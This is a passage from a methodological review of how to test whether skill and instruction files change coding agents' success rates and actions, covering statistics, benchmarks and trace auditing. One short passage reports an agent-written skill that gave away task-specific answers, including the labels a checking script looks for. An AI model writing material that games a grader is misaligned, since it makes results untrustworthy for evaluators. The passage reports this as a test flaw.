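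Doubling the effect to 10 points cuts the number needed to about 155. Halving the share of discordant pairs to 10%, with the effect still at 5 points, cuts it to about 312 because there is less noise. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfairness, gives the requirement as about 30 discordant pairs for a three-to-one split.

Because the share of discordant pairs is hard to guess in advance, Schepers and colleagues recommend estimating it partway through the test and then adjusting the sample size. The tester counts the discordant pairs without looking at which condition did better, so the adjustment does not increase the risk of a false positive.

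Online calculators can lead users to plan for too few pairs. In an example from Kotawala that needs 1,028 pairs, three of five common formulas and tools lead to 515 if the user applies a tempting but incorrect adjustment for pairing.

The formula also assumes independent pairs. Ten repeats of 63 tasks give 630 pairs but cover only 63 tasks, so a few unusual tasks can dominate the result. One solution is to average the repeats for each task and compare the averages. Jarmak describes a comparison on five tasks in which one setup led by 0.054, largely because it led by 0.300 on a single task. After three repeats per setup, the overall difference fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

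More repeats reduce the effect of noise from individual runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 coding tasks takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result may mean that the file has no effect or that the test was too small to detect one. If the file has a real 5-point benefit and 20% of pairs are discordant, McNemar's test on 100 pairs would miss the benefit about four times in five.

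An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The tester chooses a margin, say 5 points in either direction. A common method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare the conditions equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. With 100 pairs and ten flips each way, the interval runs from about −7.4 to +7.4 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 626 pairs and an almost even split of 125 flips, it runs from about −3 to +3, which supports equivalence. If the true difference is zero, the test needs about 685 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

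*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, can return a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". It runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a required level and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required level of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, 50 or 100 runs are inconclusive, while 200 are enough to pass.

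AgentAssay can reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this took 22 runs on average, compared with 100 under the fixed plan.

When comparing two versions of an agent, AgentAssay returns "pass" if the difference is not statistically significant and the test had enough power. This is a weaker standard than an equivalence test. The rule would pass a version that scored 2.5 points worse in the 626-pair example, even though the 90% interval would extend to a loss of about 5.4 points, beyond the 5-point margin.

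AgentAssay also deliberately alters prompts by replacing words with synonyms, reordering instructions, inserting noise or dropping an instruction. Because the agent's output varies anyway, AgentAssay counts a change as detected only if the pass-or-fail verdict, the pass rate or the distribution of outputs or actions differs by more than ordinary variation would explain.

Equal success rates do not show that the agent ignored the text, even over many runs. Bhardwaj tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4-Maverick on tasks where the pass rate stayed at 100%, so comparing passes and failures detected no changes. Bhardwaj also reduced each run to a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers, covering features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the errors. Comparing these fingerprints signaled a difference in 86% of cases. The experiment included no deliberately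 planted regression, so it does not establish how many of these signals were correct. Still, the result shows why a skill test on easy tasks should record actions as well as success.

### Leaks to check for

The agent may never open the file. Jarmak describes a task on which an agent took 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so having the tool available could not have affected the answer. Testers can find such cases in the session log. Jarmak advises setting the rule for excluding tasks before looking at the outcomes. Even then, the runs in which the agent opened the file may not represent the rest, because whether it opens a file can depend on how hard the task is.

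Even without the file, the agent may find the same information elsewhere. The changelog format, for example, could also appear in AGENTS.md, the repository's history, the agent's stored lessons or a second copy of the skill in the user's home folder. Before the run, the tester can find exact copies by searching for distinctive text such as `~KM`. *SKT* similarly checks the task materials for skill rules copied verbatim. Neither method catches a paraphrase, so the tester should also read the logs of successful runs without the file to see where the agent found the answer.

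Deleting a skill may also remove the request to consult it. For example, a user's prompt might say "Publish this package with the publish-package skill." If the tester deletes both the skill and its mention in the prompt, any difference could come from the missing request. If the mention stays, the agent may waste time searching for the missing file. A prompt that says only "Publish this package" avoids both problems. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) uses a checklist that requires each request to state the goal without naming the skill or giving away its steps. The skill's entry in the harness's list is also a reminder, and only a version that keeps the name and description, such as the empty wrapper, preserves it.

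## Removing the file and comparing success rates

In the large 2026 tests that ran agents with and without skill files, skills written by people raised the average success rate. But most of the gain came from a minority of tasks, and some skills caused failures.

### Average gains from curated skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected tasks from volunteers, such as estimating flood risk or scheduling factory machines. Each task comes with one or more skills, a reference solution and a script that checks the result. The June 2026 version has 87 tasks in eight domains. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with its skills installed and three times without. The task descriptions never name a skill, so the agent has to find and open it.

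Average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points, and all 18 combinations improved. The table shows eight of them, including those with the largest and smallest gains.

| Model and harness | Success without skills | Success with skills | Gain in points | Runs in which the agent opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
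| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 46.4% |

Agents that opened skills more often did not reliably gain more from them. Claude Opus 4.8 opened a skill in 84% of runs and gained 8.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened one in 54% of runs and gained 19.0 points.

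The first version, from February 2026, reported a similar gain of 16.2 points on 84 tasks with seven combinations. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks have changed. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), 79 of the current 87 tasks were also in an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have new instructions, skills or environments.

Newer models also succeed more often with skill files. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a set of reruns that the testing company updated in November, reports gains of 21.0 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 17.6 for Grok 4.6. It lists gains for only 10 of its 36 entries, in descending order, so those 10 may be the largest.

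In Li and colleagues' results, the ten tasks that improved most gained 67 points on average and accounted for nearly half of the overall gain. One of these tasks is to find flood-risk stations from river data. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs succeeded. With the skill, which names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gives the function calls for it, 68.5% succeeded. That distribution may well have been in the models' training data, but agents rarely chose it without the skill.

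Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, compared with 16 of 84 in the first version. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 runs per condition, which chance could easily produce. Li and colleagues compared the logs and found plausible causes, including skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method or a tool the agent could not debug. The logs make it more credible that skills did harm on these tasks, but the success rates alone don't establish it.

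Li and colleagues also report that tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7 points. Only five tasks are in the longest group, and they differ from the others in other ways too. Testing whether length matters would require comparing the original skill with a shortened version on the same task.

### Criticism of SkillsBench

In the first version, the gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique in an AI evaluation newsletter, objects that healthcare had only two tasks and that manufacturing, which had the second-largest gain, had only three. It attributes the uneven coverage partly to rewarding contributors with co-authorship, which appeals more to academics than to nurses or lawyers. Requiring automatic checks also excludes work that needs judgment, such as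 deciding whether a contract clause is enforceable.

A more serious objection is that contributors submitted the skills together with the tasks, and every skill file the reviewers examined came from the person who wrote its task. One task asks the agent to compare hedge-fund holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and its skill includes a script for comparing exactly those quarters. The skill fits the task unusually well, though it doesn't contain the answer. Success on this task rose from zero to 68.5% in the later results.

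Li and colleagues forbid skills from containing values taken from the task, and an automated audit checks for violations, though the hedge-fund script suggests that it can miss some. Reviewers also ran agents with and without the skills before accepting a task, and the criteria reject tasks that agents can solve without procedural guidance. The average gain therefore comes from tasks chosen partly because a skill was likely to help, so it doesn't measure how often the files in an ordinary skill store make a difference.

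The June version addresses some of the criticism. It groups the tasks into eight broader domains and warns against drawing general conclusions from the two smallest. It also calls its setting optimistic, because its skills average 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. But it keeps the automatic checks, and contributors still supply the skills along with the tasks.

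According to the critique, the 16.2-point gain may be an upper bound, because in practice an agent must find the right skill among many. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to test this by comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and the agent's own choice from an installed library, with and without memory of earlier work. It has not yet reported results.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

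Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills. In the first version, the agent wrote down relevant procedures before starting the task. Average success fell by 1.3 points across five combinations, which is close to no effect. They concluded that models cannot reliably write the procedures that help them.

In the June version, one agent session writes the skill using Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and a fresh session attempts the task. Success rates with these skills were lower than without skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues then examined runs with extreme results and found several problems with the test itself.

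In 10 of 12 audited runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the second agent never listed, read or mentioned the new skill. The skill's content could not have affected those runs. If most runs were like this, something other than that content must explain much of the drop.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the two sessions shared a working environment and a single attempt. On a 3D model conversion task, the first session produced a correct conversion while writing the skill, but the attempt ended before the second session delivered one. In another case, the agent passed every time, but the written skill gave it the answers for that one task by naming the exact page components to repair and the labels that the checking script would look for.

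The content of one written skill did cause errors. The skill gave a 3D scan's units as millimeters and included an instruction to convert them, and both runs that used it reported a mass off by a factor of about a thousand. However, the maintainers later changed the check to accept the millimeter reading as well. The results show that this way of producing skills did not help, but they are weak evidence about whether models can write useful ones.

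### Tasks that skills help or harm

*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted helpful and harmful flips across 513 pairs of runs. Each pair consisted of one run with skills enabled and one without, on the same task. The tasks involved function calling, customer service and a text simulation of household chores. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

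Enabling skills helped in about 69 pairs (13.5%), did harm in about 43 (8.4%) and had no clear effect in about 401 (78.2%). If skills were equally likely to help or harm, the 112 pairs with a clear change would split at least this unevenly about 2% of the time, so the net benefit of 5 percentage points is probably real. This calculation is approximate because some tasks appear with two models.

The harmful share is less certain because Chen and colleagues give no rerun baseline for these pairs. Some of the 43 harmful flips, and a similar number of the helpful ones, may be due to chance. The 78.2% also doesn't mean that agents ignored the skills in those pairs.

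Skills in the harmful pairs matched the task's wording and topic about as closely as skills in the helpful pairs, so removing irrelevant skills from the library would have prevented few of the failures.

Dong and colleagues found the same when they studied 125 failures by Claude Opus 4.6, run in the OpenCode harness on tasks from SkillsBench and a second benchmark of repository work. Only 2 failures happened mainly because the skill did not apply to the task. In 86, a relevant skill led the agent to build part of the result wrongly, leave part of it out or run out of time. In another 24, the agent put the result in the wrong place, and in the remaining 13 it worked with software or settings that differed from those used in the check.

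The examples show how a relevant skill can mislead. In one task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. It divided by GDP but did not multiply by 100 when it had the skill under study, although it did when it had a similar skill. Another task required several configurable settings, including the choice of model. The skill's example listed every setting except the choice of model, and the agent left it out too.

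In a third case, the repository contained an old version of a spreadsheet library that no longer ran properly. The agent installed a newer copy elsewhere and tested its work against that copy, but the official check used the one in the repository. In the comparison run, the agent repaired the old library and passed.

These 125 cases cannot show how often skills cause failures, because Dong and colleagues searched for failures. They added up to five public skills per benchmark skill to create more comparisons, then discarded most of the candidates. Of the 70 cases in which the agent failed with a skill and passed without one, they kept 38 after removing duplicates, cases with weak evidence and cases with likely errors in the checks.

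### Comparing tasks with and without a retrieved skill

Agents often leave skills unopened, but comparing the runs in which they opened one with the runs in which they did not can be a misleading way to judge whether skills help. In Li and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands succeeded in 68.7% of runs in which it opened a skill and in about 34% of the rest. In Chen and colleagues' function-calling tests, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 13.4% of runs in which it opened a skill and 22.8% of those in which it did not, even though enabling skills raised its overall success from 14.1% to 18.5%.

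Neither comparison measures the skills' effect, because the agent decides when to open one. Skills will look helpful if the agent tends to open them on easy tasks, and harmful if it tends to open them on hard ones.

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) measured this bias with 17 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, on short programming problems and math problems. In the skill-enabled run, the model could search a library of nine coding skills or eight math skills, and each search returned the full text of the three best matches. The skill-disabled run had neither the search tool nor the sentences describing it. Each model gave a single answer to a problem, so the test is much simpler than most agent work.

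Let N be the number of tasks, b the helpful flips and c the harmful flips. The overall effect of enabling skills is

overall effect = (b − c) / N.

Cho and Park then take only the tasks where the model searched and received a skill. With the subscript r for these tasks, the retrieval-conditioned effect is

R = (bᵣ − cᵣ) / nᵣ.

If S is the same calculation for the nₛ tasks where no skill was retrieved, then

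overall effect = (nᵣ/N) × R + (nₛ/N) × S.

Suppose an agent attempts 80 tasks and retrieves a skill on 30 of them:

| Tasks | Number | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill retrieved | 30 | 3 | 6 | −10 |
| No skill retrieved | 50 | 3 | 1 | +4 |
| All | 80 | 6 | 7 | −1.25 |

The agent did 10 points worse on tasks where it retrieved a skill but 4 points better on the others, so the overall effect is close to zero. The gain can't come from skill text, since the agent received none on those tasks. It could be chance or an effect of having the search tool.

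Now suppose the agent tends to search on easy tasks. Without skills, it passes 24 of the first 30 tasks (80%) and 20 of the other 50 (40%). With skills enabled, the flips change these totals to 21 of 30 (70%) and 22 of 50 (44%). The agent does 10 points worse on the first group, which was 40 points easier to begin with. Someone who looked only at the skill-enabled runs would see 70% success with a retrieved skill and 44% without, and might wrongly credit the skills with a gain of 26 points.

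Cho and Park found many such reversals. They could compare the two measures for 13 of the 17 models, because the other four rarely or never retrieved coding skills. The measures had opposite signs for 5, 6 and 3 of the 13 models on three sets of 80 programming problems, and for 3 of the 13 on a second programming benchmark. In 10 of these 17 reversals, the simple comparison made skills look helpful while the paired comparison showed harm. In the other seven, the opposite happened.

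Some of the reversals rest on little data. One model counts as a reversal with +1.8 points on the simple comparison and −1.4 on the paired one, a net difference of one task. DeepSeek-V3.2's largest reversal has +46.2 points on the simple comparison, but the model searched on 78 of the 80 problems, so that figure compares 78 tasks with two. Its paired result is much more reliable, with 19 harmful flips and one helpful one, a loss of 23.1 points. The count of reversals is therefore uncertain, but there are clear cases where a model did worse on the tasks where it retrieved a skill.

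### Empty, filler, random and corrupted skills

The harm could come from the skills' content or from something else about the skill-enabled run. To find out which, Cho and Park changed what the search returned for two models that had done badly. In the empty condition, the search returned no usable skill. In the others, it returned uninformative filler, irrelevant skills chosen at random, or corrupted skills with misleading content. The table gives the effects in points relative to the run without the search tool.

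| Search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2, tasks with retrieval | DeepSeek-V3.2, all tasks | Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, tasks with retrieval | Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Nothing usable | none | −10.0 | none | −15.4 |
| Filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Random skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Corrupted skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

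Both models lost at least 10 points when they could search but received no skill. Much of the harm therefore occurs even without skill text. Offering the search tool adds instructions to the prompt and gives the model something to do besides answer the question.

The math results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a math skill, yet it scored 65.8 points lower with the search tool available. Llama-3.3-70B lost 39.4 points on the problems where it retrieved a skill, but about 44 points, calculated from Cho and Park's totals, on the problems where it didn't.

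The differences between the kinds of text are harder to interpret, because the normal results combine three different sets of 80 problems, while the other conditions repeat one set three times. This may explain why DeepSeek did less badly with corrupted skills than with normal ones, which would be strange if it relied on their content. When Cho and Park compared normal skills with filler on shared problems, Gemini did worse with the normal skills by 3.8 to 14.0 points, though only the largest of its three differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek did the same or slightly better with the normal skills. These controls show that the search setup can do harm without relevant skill text, but not whether the skills' content adds to that harm.

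### Selecting tasks by what happened in one run

The retrieval-conditioned effect compares each task with itself, so differences in task difficulty don't bias it. However, the skill-enabled run determines which tasks count, so the comparison is still biased if chance events in that run affect both the decision to search and the final result.

Suppose a skill is useless. In half of its runs on a task, an agent works smoothly and passes 80% of the time. In the other half, it gets stuck and passes 20% of the time, and it searches for a skill only when it is stuck. The runs with a retrieved skill then have a 20% success rate, compared with 50% for the skill-disabled runs, so the skill appears to lower the success rate by 30 points. The runs without a retrieved skill appear to do 30 points better than the skill-disabled runs. Comparing all the skill-enabled runs with the skill-disabled runs correctly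 shows no effect.

Cho and Park acknowledge that the skill-enabled run determines which tasks are compared and that their measure is not an unbiased causal effect. The bias is probably small for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the programming problems, because it retrieved a skill on about 97% of them, which left little room for selection. The bias could be larger for a model that searches only occasionally, and larger still on a long task, where an agent has many chances to get stuck before it opens a file.

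The overall effect avoids this bias because it includes every task, but it dilutes the effect of skills the agent rarely opens. Another solution is to split the run just before the agent opens a skill. One copy opens it and the other continues without it. Both have the same history up to that point. Chen and colleagues used such splits to train models to decide when a skill is worth opening.

A tester could also pick the tasks in advance, using separate runs to find those on which the agent usually opens a skill. New runs on those tasks, with and without the skill, would then give a fair comparison. Either method would suit a tester who wants to know how an opened file affects the agent's work, apart from whether the agent opens it.

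### What removing the file leaves unexplained

Removing a skill file removes its relevant content, its length, its format and the prompt to consult it all at once, so even a fair comparison with many repeats can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues, who had no matched control, say that part of their average gain could come from the extra context. Length can also be a drawback. In 43 of the 182 cases where Dong and colleagues found that a skill made a successful run much more expensive, the main cause was the amount of text in the skill's body.

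Suppose the publishing skill raises the share of correct releases from 40% to 70%. The agent may do better because it needs the rule about the tilde and the initials. The numbered list may instead lead it to check its work more carefully, in which case another checklist might work as well. Or the skill's name and description may remind it that a release needs a changelog, whose format it then finds in an old branch of the repository. All three would produce the same gain, but only in the first case could the owner change the changelog's format by editing step 3.

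## Removing the file and comparing actions

Some testers also compare the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it edits, with and without the skill or instruction file, because an agent can work differently and still have the same success rate.

### Instruction files and the commands agents run

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran four coding agents on two sets of programming tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, contains issues from popular Python repositories that had no instruction files, so the researchers had models write the files. The second, CTXBench, contains 138 tasks they collected from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own instruction files. The table gives success rates in percent, each with a standard error of about 3 to 4 points.

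| Model and harness | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model-written file | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, model-written file | CTXBench, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

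The developers' files raised success by an average of 2.4 points and the model-written files lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* reports that automatically written files tend to lower success, but in the current version of the paper, Gloaguen and colleagues conclude only that instruction files do not generally improve success.

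The effect on actions was much clearer. With an instruction file, agents ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files. Model-written files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. GPT-5.1 mini often ran several commands to find and reread instruction files that were already in its context.

Agents also followed specific instructions. They ran uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The file may not explain the whole gap, because these figures compare different repositories, and a project whose file mentions uv is probably set up for it anyway. Better evidence that agents depended on the text is that, on the same tasks, they used uv and repository-specific tools more often with an instruction file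 than without one.

Descriptions of how a repository is organized were less useful, since agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with them as without them. But when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the repositories' other documentation, model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7 points for the three models they retested. This suggests the files had mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere.

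*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found little change in success rates. The study covers 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Codex attempted all 17 tasks, and Claude Code attempted 15. Each agent worked with no instruction file, with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or with a set of topic pages it could open when needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 45 runs with no file, 25 of 45 with the full file and 25 of 45 with topic pages. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51 runs in the same three conditions.

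Khatri estimates that the true differences are below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but does not present these as firm limits. In simulations, a study of this size detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. On most tasks an agent either always passed or always failed, so few tasks could show any effect. When Khatri inspected runs that had narrowly failed, the cause was a mistake in the code, not a missing fact that AGENTS.md could have supplied.

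One repository's file did seem to change how Claude Code worked. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text. Average running time fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 and 2,032 seconds, respectively. The number of full-suite runs fell on three of the four tasks with usable counts, but chance could easily produce that pattern (p = 0.25). Khatri also found it only after looking through the data. Still, this is the change one would expect if the agent had taken the warning into account.

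### Why the studies disagree about cost

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that instruction files save time. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, median running time fell 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%. They checked 50 results by hand for empty or trivial changes but did not test whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

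The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, while Lulla and colleagues emphasized running time and output tokens. Without the file, the median run read about 117,000 tokens and produced 2,925, so output was a small part of the total. With the file, median input rose by 3.4%, so a typical run could finish sooner and write less without costing less. Mean total tokens fell by about 10%, but that change was not statistically significant.

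The content of the instructions probably matters too, because an instruction to run tests adds work and a warning about a slow test suite can save work. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on CTXBench, with no significant change in success. Lulla and colleagues used only developer-written files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. Their tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines.

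Khatri attributes both cost results largely to the effect of adding text to a prompt. A longer prompt could explain higher costs, but not why the agents in the earlier study finished sooner and wrote less. Khatri also suggests that the studies' results differ because one used OpenAI's models and the other Anthropic's. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 in Codex and found higher costs for all their agents. In Khatri's own Codex runs, time and output tokens varied by less than 4% between conditions.

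### Skills that change particular actions

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills. For each skill, a model wrote ten tasks that called for it, with automatic checks. Four agent setups attempted every task once with the skill and once without it. Two used Codex, with GPT-5.4-mini or Kimi-K2.6, and two used Claude Code, with Kimi-K2.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness loaded the whole skill at the start, so the agents did not have to open it themselves. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it.

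A statistical test classified four skills as helpful, two as harmful and the other 92 as having no clear effect. Even if none of the 98 had any effect, a test at the 5% level would classify about five as helpful or harmful by chance, so the classifications are weak evidence on their own. The agents' actions give stronger evidence in some cases.

One of the helpful skills describes Viper, a library for reading configuration settings. Agents used Viper in 20 of 40 runs without the skill and in all 40 runs with it, and the share of checks passed rose from 59.6% to 77.3%. The agents would probably have used Viper in about half of the skill runs even without the skill.

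Whether an action depends on a skill can also vary by agent. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the missing test software on all ten tasks when it had a skill for the testing tool Vitest, but on only four without the skill. The other three combinations installed it on nine or ten tasks even without the skill. Installation commands in a log would therefore be good evidence that GPT-5.4-mini depended on the skill, but not that the others did.

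Some effects of a skill are recognizable because the agent reproduces a detail from it. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder named `ci/`. Haiku 4.5 put them there without the skill and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the `.github/workflows/` location shown in the skill's template and failed 14 checks. It made the same mistake on two other tasks for that skill.

### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

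Comparing whole logs by hand is slow, and two agents can do the same work in a different order. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, automated the comparison. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 tasks from an earlier, smaller version of SWE-Skills-Bench, once with the skill and once without it. Their software then processed each pair in five steps:

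1. It parses the log into events of five types: reading, writing, searching, running a command and thinking.
2. It splits each run into phases. Orientation lasts until the first edit, implementation covers the edits, validation covers tests and builds, debugging covers edits after a failed test, and finalization covers the closing actions.
3. It aligns the two runs, matching phases of the same type. Within matched phases, it pairs passages of reasoning that use similar words, along with the actions that follow them.
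4. It records a divergence when the paired actions affect different files, write different content or have different outcomes, or when an action appears in only one run. A separate check finds files that the agent wrote only in the run with the skill.
5. It applies fixed rules to label the divergences with possible effects of the skill. A divergence can receive several labels or none.

The table describes the five labels.

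| Label | What the rules look for in the run with the skill | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | A step from the skill that the agent omits without it | 0.22 |
| Edge-case prompting | Extra code for a special case that the skill lists | 3.80 |
| Redundant exploration | More work that leads to nearly the same result | 0.86 |
| Surface anchoring | Text copied from the skill that does not fit the project | 3.76 |
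| Concept bleed | Additional material that the task did not request | 2.02 |

The average pass rate rose by 0.3 points, and 45 of the 49 tasks had the same pass rate in both runs. Yet the software recorded 696 divergences and assigned 522 labels. Only about 11 of those labels were procedural scaffolding, the clearest sign that an agent took a step because the skill contained it.

Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the share of tests that passed without the skill.

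| Tests passed without the skill | Tasks | Change in pass rate, in points | Divergences | Labels | Labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 37 | −0.5 | 531 | 415 | 11.2 |
| 50% to under 90% | 10 | +3.6 | 141 | 92 | 9.2 |
| Under 50% | 2 | 0.0 | 24 | 15 | 7.5 |

The first group accounts for 80% of the labels, mainly because it contains 76% of the tasks. The pass rate on these tasks had little room to rise, even if the skill improved the agent's work. On twelve of them, the agent used at least 1.5 times as many tokens with the skill and did no better.

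The labels do not reliably separate good effects from bad ones. On a task about defensive shell scripts, the pass rate rose by 18.2 points, yet 10 of the 16 labels were surface anchoring, which Zhou and colleagues classify as harmful. The pass rate fell on only one task, by 20 points, and none of that task's nine divergences received a label.

### How many divergences are due to chance

Zhou and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so some of the 696 divergences must come from ordinary variation between runs. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate this variation. They had planned three runs per condition on 17 tasks but chose instead to cover all 49 tasks once per condition.

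Agents often take different actions on identical input. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models on 200 questions that required looking up facts. Ten runs with identical input produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. A long programming task gives an agent many more chances to act differently.

In one published example, a task in the programming language Clojure, the two agents searched for different words and files, then wrote essentially equivalent code with the same pass rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the skill influenced what the agent searched for and in what order. But the skill recommends a special set of Clojure tools, and neither agent used them in the published part of the log. Two runs without the skill might have differed just as much.

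A second run without the skill would help measure how many divergences the skill did not cause. The tester would use the same software to compare the two no-skill runs, treating one as if it had the skill and using the same skill file to assign labels. Since neither agent saw the file, any divergence would come from chance or from an error in the method. Suppose this comparison found 9 divergences per task, while the original pairs averaged 14.2. The skill would then account for about 5 per task, although the counts would not show which ones.

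The tester should also reverse the roles of the two runs, because the check for extra files covers only one of them. It would help to compare two runs that both have the skill as well, because longer runs have more places to differ and the skill greatly increased token use on some tasks. As with the rerun baseline for pass-or-fail results, the average of the two comparisons would be a fairer estimate of chance variation than either alone.

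Labels are probably less affected by chance than raw divergences, because most require a match with the skill's text. Surface anchoring, for instance, requires a sequence of at least three words or symbols to appear in the skill and in the code written with it, but not in the code written without it. A common line of code could still match by coincidence, and the no-skill comparison would show how often that happens.

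It would also be useful to report different kinds of divergence separately. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the details it passes to them, and predicts that the order varies less between identical runs. If so, a step that appears only with the skill is better evidence that the agent depends on the skill than a changed search term is.

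To test one instruction, a tester can choose an action in advance and count how often agents take it over many runs. The Viper result comes close to this, and it is more convincing than any single divergence in the 49 pairs because the difference recurs across tasks and agents.

### Opening a skill and following its steps

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores two stages of skill use separately. Trigger records whether the agent opened the relevant skill after seeing only its name and description. Compliance is the weighted share of required steps that the agent carried out. A separate score, Boundary, measures whether it avoided forbidden actions. The benchmark has 79 public skills and 177 tasks, and the researchers tested eight models on it in both Claude Code and Codex. The table shows some of the results.

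| Model and harness | Runs in which the agent opened the skill | Compliance, all runs | Compliance, runs in which it opened the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 97.2% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 96.6% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 94.0% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Codex | 88.1% | 59.9% | 62.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6, Claude Code | 33.7% | 44.7% | 57.6% |
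| Kimi-K2.6, Codex | 70.6% | 48.9% | 52.9% |

GPT-5.5 opened the skill almost every time but carried out only about 50–60% of the required steps. Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code opened it in only a third of runs, but when it did, it complied about as closely as the stronger models. Putting the whole skill in the prompt mainly helped models that often failed to open it. Overall scores hardly changed for models that used the skill either way.

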